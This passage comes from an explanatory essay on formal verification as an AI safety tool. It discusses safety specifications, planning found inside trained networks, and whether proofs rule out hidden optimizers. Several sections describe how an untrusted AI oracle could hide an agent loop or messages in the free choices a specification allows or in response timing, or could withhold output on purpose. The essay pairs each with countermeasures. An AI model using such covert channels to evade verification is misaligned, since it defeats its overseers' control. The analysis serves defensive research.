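Other researchers want specifications that cover the robot too. Omohundro would rather close the gap between the specification and the world than rely on layers of defence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he and Tegmark wrote with others, proposes three components: a world model that describes how an AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI stays within them, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

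The paper's first author, David Dalrymple, was also directing a similar programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) set the programme's goal, which was to prototype and demonstrate a toolkit for safety measures that would suit any frontier AI and be as rigorous as those society expects for critical infrastructure.

A simple case shows what such a specification involves. Suppose a robot can detect a person 1.2 metres ahead, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. From speed v, it travels

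0.1v + v²/(2 × 2)

metres before it stops. At 2 metres per second, that comes to exactly 1.2 metres. If the oracle proves that its program never drives the robot faster than that, it follows that the robot always stops in time. But this conclusion is about the model. If someone spills oil and the brakes manage only 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 2.2 metres, and the proof is as valid as ever.

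Andrew Dickson made this kind of objection in a 2024 critique. He argued that proofs give strong guarantees about systems of symbols, not about the world, and that the most worrying AI threats involve things far too complex to model precisely enough, such as human bodies and societies. Even with a perfect model, people would have to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to use it. Klaus and colleagues faced a small version of this problem in their verification work. When a proof depended on something outside the program, they had to describe it with axioms, and choosing the axioms was a design decision that no proof could settle.

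For the robot, the firm can use a cautious model instead of an exact one. If it assumes that the brakes may slow the robot by only 1 metre per second squared, it can limit the robot to about 1.45 metres per second and still guarantee that it stops within 1.2 metres. This limit reduces the robot's speed by about a quarter, but the firm no longer has to predict oil spills, provided that none is worse than it allowed for. Engineers build bridges and lifts with safety margins on the same principle.

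Dickson's objection is much stronger where no such margin exists. A robot's stopping distance depends on a few quantities that people can measure and bound. Nobody knows which quantities determine whether a memo will persuade a manager to connect the warehouse software to the bank account, or what values would be safe.

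## Whether meeting a specification rules out an optimizer inside the code

A proof that a program meets its specification usually doesn't show whether the program contains an optimizer. The specifications that the logistics firm gives its oracle describe acceptable results, and a program may reach those results in any way. To sort ten box numbers, one program might swap neighbouring numbers until they are all in order. Another might generate all 3,628,800 possible orders, count the misplaced pairs in each, and keep the order with the fewest. Only the second program is an optimizer, but a proof checker can accept both.

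### Optimizers with proofs

Some specifications almost require an optimizer. IsaSAT, for example, is a SAT solver verified in the proof assistant Isabelle. Suppose it has to satisfy three conditions. Robot 1 or robot 2 must take an order, robot 1 can take it only if the lift is free, and robot 1 can take it only if the lift is busy. The solver might first guess that robot 1 takes the order. The lift would then have to be both free and busy, so the solver records that robot 1 doesn't take the order and concludes that robot 2 does. On hard problems, it goes through a huge number of these cycles of guessing, finding a contradiction and recording a new condition.

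The developers proved that IsaSAT always stops, and that it returns a solution if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none, although the current version may stop without an answer if its tables outgrow the space they can use. It solved 166 problems from the 2022 SAT Competition within 5,000 seconds each, compared with 40 for an early version. *IsaSAT Releases* reports that IsaSAT did not finish last in the 2023 competition, though it trailed the other solvers on problems with no solution.

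A SAT solver can also make plans. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020) verified a program that turns a planning problem into logical conditions. For a chosen length h, the conditions have a solution whenever a plan of at most h steps exists. A SAT solver looks for the solution, and a second verified program turns it into a plan that is proven to reach the goal. If there is no solution, the planner tries a larger h. When they tested a leading unverified planner against theirs, they found that it sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a certain length existed. Their planner was about ten times slower, but in this case verification made an optimizer more reliable.

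### Planning inside trained networks

A programmer can find the search in IsaSAT by reading its source code. A trained neural network consists of weights that nobody wrote by hand, so researchers have had to look for planning in its internal activity.

Some of this work uses Sokoban, a computer puzzle in which a warehouse worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. The worker can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied a network that repeats the same computation and carries information forward each time. The researchers extracted the network's planned moves using *probes*, simple models trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The extracted plan predicted the network's moves poorly at first, but improved rapidly when the network had extra computation steps before moving.

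*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that showing the network the first position ten times, which gives it more time to compute, improved its solve rate by 4.7%. The paper also located many parts of the network that directly represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later. The time the network spent computing did not correlate with how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, did on the same levels. The network therefore seems to plan differently from A*, and a detector that recognised only textbook search algorithms might miss it.

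Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs of planning in a network that does a fixed amount of computation for each move. They tested the neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without the search program it normally runs with. The network has 15 layers and chooses a move in a single pass. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not, since these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

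They then replaced the network's internal activity for one square at a time with its activity from a slightly altered position. Interfering in the tenth layer with the square where the player's following move should land lowered the log odds of the correct immediate move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. Interfering with the most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the immediate move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55. A simple probe could also read the player's following move from the network with 92% accuracy.

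Leela's developers had trained this network to match the moves that the separate search program explored most. That target specified only which moves to prefer, but the network still learned to look ahead. Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles with a single winning line, so their results don't show how many alternatives the network compares or whether it would count as an optimizer in the strict sense.

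A network can also compute a solution that its final output doesn't show, so testing outputs alone would miss it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) read the same network's preferred move after each layer. It collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the network's final output was a different one. Of these puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice. The look-ahead worked normally in them, but the later layers favoured safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from safe play, it chose the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

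### An argument from code injection

Advocates of formal verification have an argument that seems to point the other way. It concerns attackers who trick a program into running their own code, for example by sending more data than the program has reserved space for. It has three steps:

1. The specification forbids some behaviour that the programming language can express.
2. An attacker who could run any code inside the program could produce that behaviour.
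3. The proof shows that the program never behaves that way, so no attacker can run any code they like inside it.

For example, suppose an internet service adds positive numbers and has been proven to return only positive numbers. If an attacker could run any code they chose inside it, they could make it return zero, which would contradict the proof. The proof therefore rules out such an attack, even though the specification doesn't mention code injection and its author may not know many of the techniques. This is an advantage over blocking attacks one by one, which requires programmers to think of every technique before an attacker does.

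The first step is easy to satisfy, since any specification that rules something out will do. The second step is correct only if the attacker's code controls what the program finally returns. Here is a service that runs whatever code people send it:

```
run the received code for at most a million steps
if it returned a positive number, return that number
otherwise, return 1
```

This service always returns a positive number, so it meets the specification. Attackers can still use it to run any computation of up to a million steps, including a planner, and receive the answer encoded as a positive number. Moon and Varshney's typed interface has a similar structure, with an arbitrary AI system in place of the received code.

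A specification that requires the exact sum is much stronger, because attackers can't change any digit of the result. But the service could still run the attackers' planner before doing the addition.

The third step assumes that the proof describes everything that matters about the running program. Suppose the service always returns exact sums but waits between 1 and 1,024 milliseconds before each one. If its specification doesn't mention time, the delays can carry 10 bits per answer without contradicting the proof. The memory fault in Lean's runtime, described earlier, is a more serious example of something a proof can leave out.

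Advocates extend the argument to other faults, such as one that makes a shopping agent repeat its last order instead of reading the new one. They reason that repeating the order might exceed the customer's spending limit, so a proof that the agent respects the limit rules out this fault. The proof does rule out an agent that always repeats its last order, but not one that repeats it only when doing so stays within the limit.

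The argument also assumes that the attacker is an outsider and that the program's author is trustworthy. But the logistics firm's oracle writes the program, so it doesn't need to inject code. The proof limits how any planner in that program can affect the outputs the specification covers, but it doesn't show that there is no planner. The protection depends on how many different outputs the specification allows.

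### How much choice a specification leaves

If V(x) is the set of valid outputs for an input x, a program has log₂ |V(x)| bits of free choice each time it runs on that input. The table gives some examples from the warehouse.

| What the specification requires | Valid outputs | Free choice per call |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different integers in increasing order | 1 | 0 bits |
| Ten orders sorted by date, when five share a date and the rest all differ | 5! = 120 | 6.9 bits |
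| Ten jobs, with the three urgent ones first | 3! × 7! = 30,240 | 14.9 bits |
| Ten jobs in any order | 10! = 3,628,800 | 21.8 bits |

An oracle could write a job scheduler that uses this choice to send the 368-bit agent loop described earlier. This would take 17 lists of ten jobs each, if the jobs can go in any order. A scheduler that contains a planner could also use the choice to respond to its inputs, for example by delaying one customer's jobs, and in both cases every list would still meet the specification.

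A small omission from a specification can leave a lot of choice in the output. A list of integers has only one sorted order, even when some are equal, because swapping two equal integers changes nothing. But customer orders that share a date still have different customers and contents, so a firm that sorts them by date also has to specify how to arrange orders from the same day.

The main lean-zip theorem, quoted in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, leaves much more choice because it requires only that decompression recover the original data. Taken alone, it would be satisfied by a compressor that puts a megabyte of arbitrary data at the start of every file, as long as the decompressor skips it. A pair of programs that leave the data unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem sets no maximum size for the compressed file, so it does not limit how much can be freely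 chosen.

Requiring the compressor to produce files that any standard unzip program can read would help, but the standard formats can encode the same data in many ways. For instance, the compressor can often either write a repeated phrase out in full or point back to where it first appeared. A file with 368 independent choices of this kind could hold the whole agent loop.

### Specifications with one valid output

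The firm can remove all this choice by specifying a single valid output for every input. It could require the scheduler to order jobs by deadline, and by job number when deadlines are equal. A planner could then still run inside the scheduler, but it could not affect the list.

To write such a specification, the firm has to know exactly which output it wants. This works well for verified speed-ups of existing programs, like those described earlier, because the slow version already determines every result, but it works poorly for design work. For example, a specification might require the cheapest delivery plan, with ties broken alphabetically. Only one plan would meet it, but the oracle would have to prove that no cheaper plan exists, which can be far harder than finding a good plan.

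The proof may sometimes have to be very long. Abdulaziz and Kurz point out that general planning problems have no short certificates unless two classes of problem are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different. Checking a certificate may therefore take as long as solving the problem. The firm might have to choose between a good plan that leaves the oracle some choice and no plan.

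### Choosing at random among valid outputs

The firm can instead make the choice at random. If any order of ten jobs will do, a trusted program can shuffle the list after the scheduler returns it, which destroys any message in the order. Shuffling the lines of a program would usually break it, so complex outputs need a different method.

*How to safely use an optimizer* proposes one that makes most valid outputs unacceptable at random. Suppose there are v valid outputs, of which d are dangerous. The users randomly choose a *hash function*, which assigns each possible output a number from 1 to m, and accept only valid outputs with the number 1. The numbers look random, but anyone can quickly calculate the number for a particular output. The method works in three steps:

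1. Each dangerous output has a 1/m chance of remaining acceptable, so the chance that any of them does is at most d/m.
2. On average, v/m valid outputs remain. If the hash function treats each pair of outputs independently, the chance that none remains is at most m/v.
3. If d is much smaller than v, the users can choose an m between them that makes both of these chances small.

If there are a trillion valid outputs and a thousand dangerous ones, setting m to a billion leaves at most a one-in-a-million chance that a dangerous output remains. About 1,000 valid outputs remain, which gives the oracle 10 bits of choice. Setting m to 100 billion lowers the chance that a dangerous output remains to at most one in 100 million, but only about ten valid outputs can be expected to remain, and there is up to a 10% chance that none will.

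This requires at least a rough idea of v and d. The post says it's unclear how to choose m in practice, but argues that the range of suitable values should be very wide because plans to take over the world are rare. Lowering m after the oracle returns nothing is risky because the oracle may have returned nothing on purpose. Raising c in the contest entry described earlier is risky for the same reason. The post suggests comparing the answers of different oracles, but says they might all adopt the same strategy.

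A commenter objected that dangerous outputs may not be rare. In the commenter's example, an oracle writes a plan for curing cancer that happens to use a database that is easy to break into, and thieves then steal the oracle. Many ordinary plans contain mistakes like this, so even without hostile selection, a plan chosen at random would often contain one.

The commenter also argued that a single bit would let the oracle pick the insecure database every time. Another commenter replied that one bit only lets it choose between two complete plans. If half of all valid plans use the insecure database, at least one of two random plans will use it 75% of the time. With ten plans, the figure is 99.9%. The objection is therefore wrong about one bit, but even a few bits are too many when half of the valid outputs are dangerous.

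For code, the post's reply to another comment is that backdoors that depend on an obscure compiler bug should be very rare among valid programs. This is plausible, but one backdoored program can have many versions. If ten of its lines can go in any order, the oracle has about 3.6 million versions to try, and if m is a million, three or four of them would probably pass. The firm would have to count every version in d, or rewrite each program in a standard form before calculating its number.

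Rewriting also makes the honest oracle's job harder, because the oracle can no longer try trivial variations. If it had to find an acceptable program by trial, it would need about m different programs, each with a proof. At Yao's estimate of 15 cents per task, a billion such programs would cost $150 million. The post describes the method as a last resort, and its author would prefer that nobody build a powerful, untrustworthy oracle.

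### Noninterference

The firm may worry less about how many outputs a program can choose from than about what information guides the choice. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced a property called *noninterference* in 1982 to control this. Suppose a program takes permitted information p and secret information s, and f(p, s) is the output that outsiders see. The program has noninterference if

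f(p, s₁) = f(p, s₂) for every p, s₁ and s₂.

In other words, changing the secret inputs never changes the visible output. If the program that assigns shelves receives each box's size and the customer's name, and the names are secret, it can't encode the names in the shelf numbers or use them to give one customer's boxes worse shelves.

An ordinary postcondition can't express noninterference, because a postcondition describes one run and noninterference compares two. A common solution is to write a larger program that runs two copies of the original with the same permitted information but different secrets. The oracle then proves that the two copies always return the same output.

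Noninterference doesn't stop the oracle from sending its own message. If the oracle stores the agent loop inside a job scheduler, the scheduler can encode the loop in 17 lists of jobs, regardless of the customers' names. Noninterference mainly makes an embedded optimizer less effective by keeping it from acting on information about its targets.

Noninterference also rules out some useful programs. An invoice has to include the customer's name, and even a password checker reveals a little about the password when it rejects a guess. Programmers therefore have to add exceptions, and each exception lets some information through. If the firm wants to control leaks through timing, the definition must cover timing too. Researchers proved a form of noninterference for the seL4 kernel, but their proof does not cover such leaks.

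### Limits on effects and resources

A planner that can't influence the output may still influence something else, such as how long the program runs or how much power it uses. The firm can limit these effects separately by supplying a language with no instructions for using files or networks, as Dougherty did, and setting a maximum number of steps. Limiting the ten-number sorter to 45 comparisons would let it sort by swapping neighbours but not by trying every order.

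The firm can close the timing channel by releasing every answer after a fixed time, as Christiano's filter does for proofs. If a program usually takes a millisecond but occasionally needs a second, every answer will then take a second. A warehouse might accept that delay for a nightly schedule but not for steering robots.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that every containment method of this kind permanently limits what the AI can do. A monitor that works only in a simple language prevents the AI from making decisions that the language can't express. Requiring a proof before each action blocks safe actions whose proofs are too complicated, and limiting how many steps ahead an AI can plan prevents it from considering later consequences. These limits are serious for a general-purpose AI system, but less so for a shelf assigner, which doesn't need to plan years ahead.

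Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a program that is safe now will still be safe after it next rewrites itself. The firm can ban such rewrites, or stop the program after each one and require a new proof before it runs again. Either way, the firm loses some of the benefit of software that improves as it runs.

### Verified parts that form an agent

Even if every program the oracle delivers has no free choice and no planner, the firm may build a planner by connecting them. Suppose it orders five small modules:

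1. One lists the purchases that the firm's rules allow.
2. One calculates what stock the warehouse would have after a given purchase.
3. One calculates the expected profit from a given level of stock.
4. One picks the largest number from a list.
5. One places a given order with a supplier.

None of these modules searches for a way to achieve anything in the world. But a short loop could use them to list the allowed purchases, calculate the stock and profit that would follow from each, place the most profitable order and start again. That loop would be an agent pursuing profit with no stopping point. Similarly, in the verified planner that Abdulaziz and Kurz built, the two translation programs do no planning and the SAT solver only satisfies logical conditions, but together they make plans.

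Correctness carries over from the parts of a program to the whole much more reliably than the absence of optimizers does. Abdulaziz and Kurz split their translation into small steps and proved each one correct, as programmers do for verified compilers. If each step preserves the meaning of its input, the whole sequence does too. But a program can contain an optimizer even if none of its steps does, because a search consists of steps that are not searches themselves.

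Limits on individual modules can fail for a similar reason. For example, a cap on the size of each order doesn't limit total spending without the weekly cap described earlier. Secrecy can also fail when modules are combined. Suppose one module publishes a random digit, 5, and another adds that digit to a secret digit, 7, and publishes the last digit of the sum, 2. Neither published digit reveals anything about the secret on its own, but anyone who sees both can subtract 5 from 2, add 10 because the result is negative, and recover the 7.

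The firm therefore has to specify the whole system, including the loop, the connections between modules and the data the system keeps between passes. It could also require a person to restart the loop each day. If the oracle designs the connections, which design it chooses may matter more than any choice it makes inside the modules.

### Proofs about the network itself

If one of the modules is a trained network, its source code reveals little about how it will behave, so a useful proof has to take its weights into account. In 2024, Gross and colleagues did this for very small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list, and proved lower bounds on how often the networks were right.

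The simplest such proof is to run the network on every possible list. For four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million lists, and each further number multiplies the total by 64. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs based on how the networks worked, although shorter proofs usually gave weaker guarantees. One of these proofs might show that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it, and give an upper limit on how often small errors could make the output wrong.

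This work is the main reason for Dougherty's pessimism about proofs of how networks behave. Even for these toy networks, the computation the proofs required grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width, so a network 100 times wider would need nearly a million times as much. He regards this as roughly a negative result, and thinks it was the last real chance to verify neural networks formally in time to matter. One line of work on tiny networks isn't enough to rule out a more efficient method, but nobody has yet demonstrated one for a network of practical size.

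A bound on accuracy also wouldn't show whether the network plans. A proof that Leela's network finds the best move in a certain share of positions would apply equally to a giant table that lists the same moves. To find out whether the network plans, the firm would need a proof that describes its internal steps and a definition of planning precise enough to check them against. Without both, the firm has to treat the network much as it treats the oracle, and verify the software that receives its outputs.
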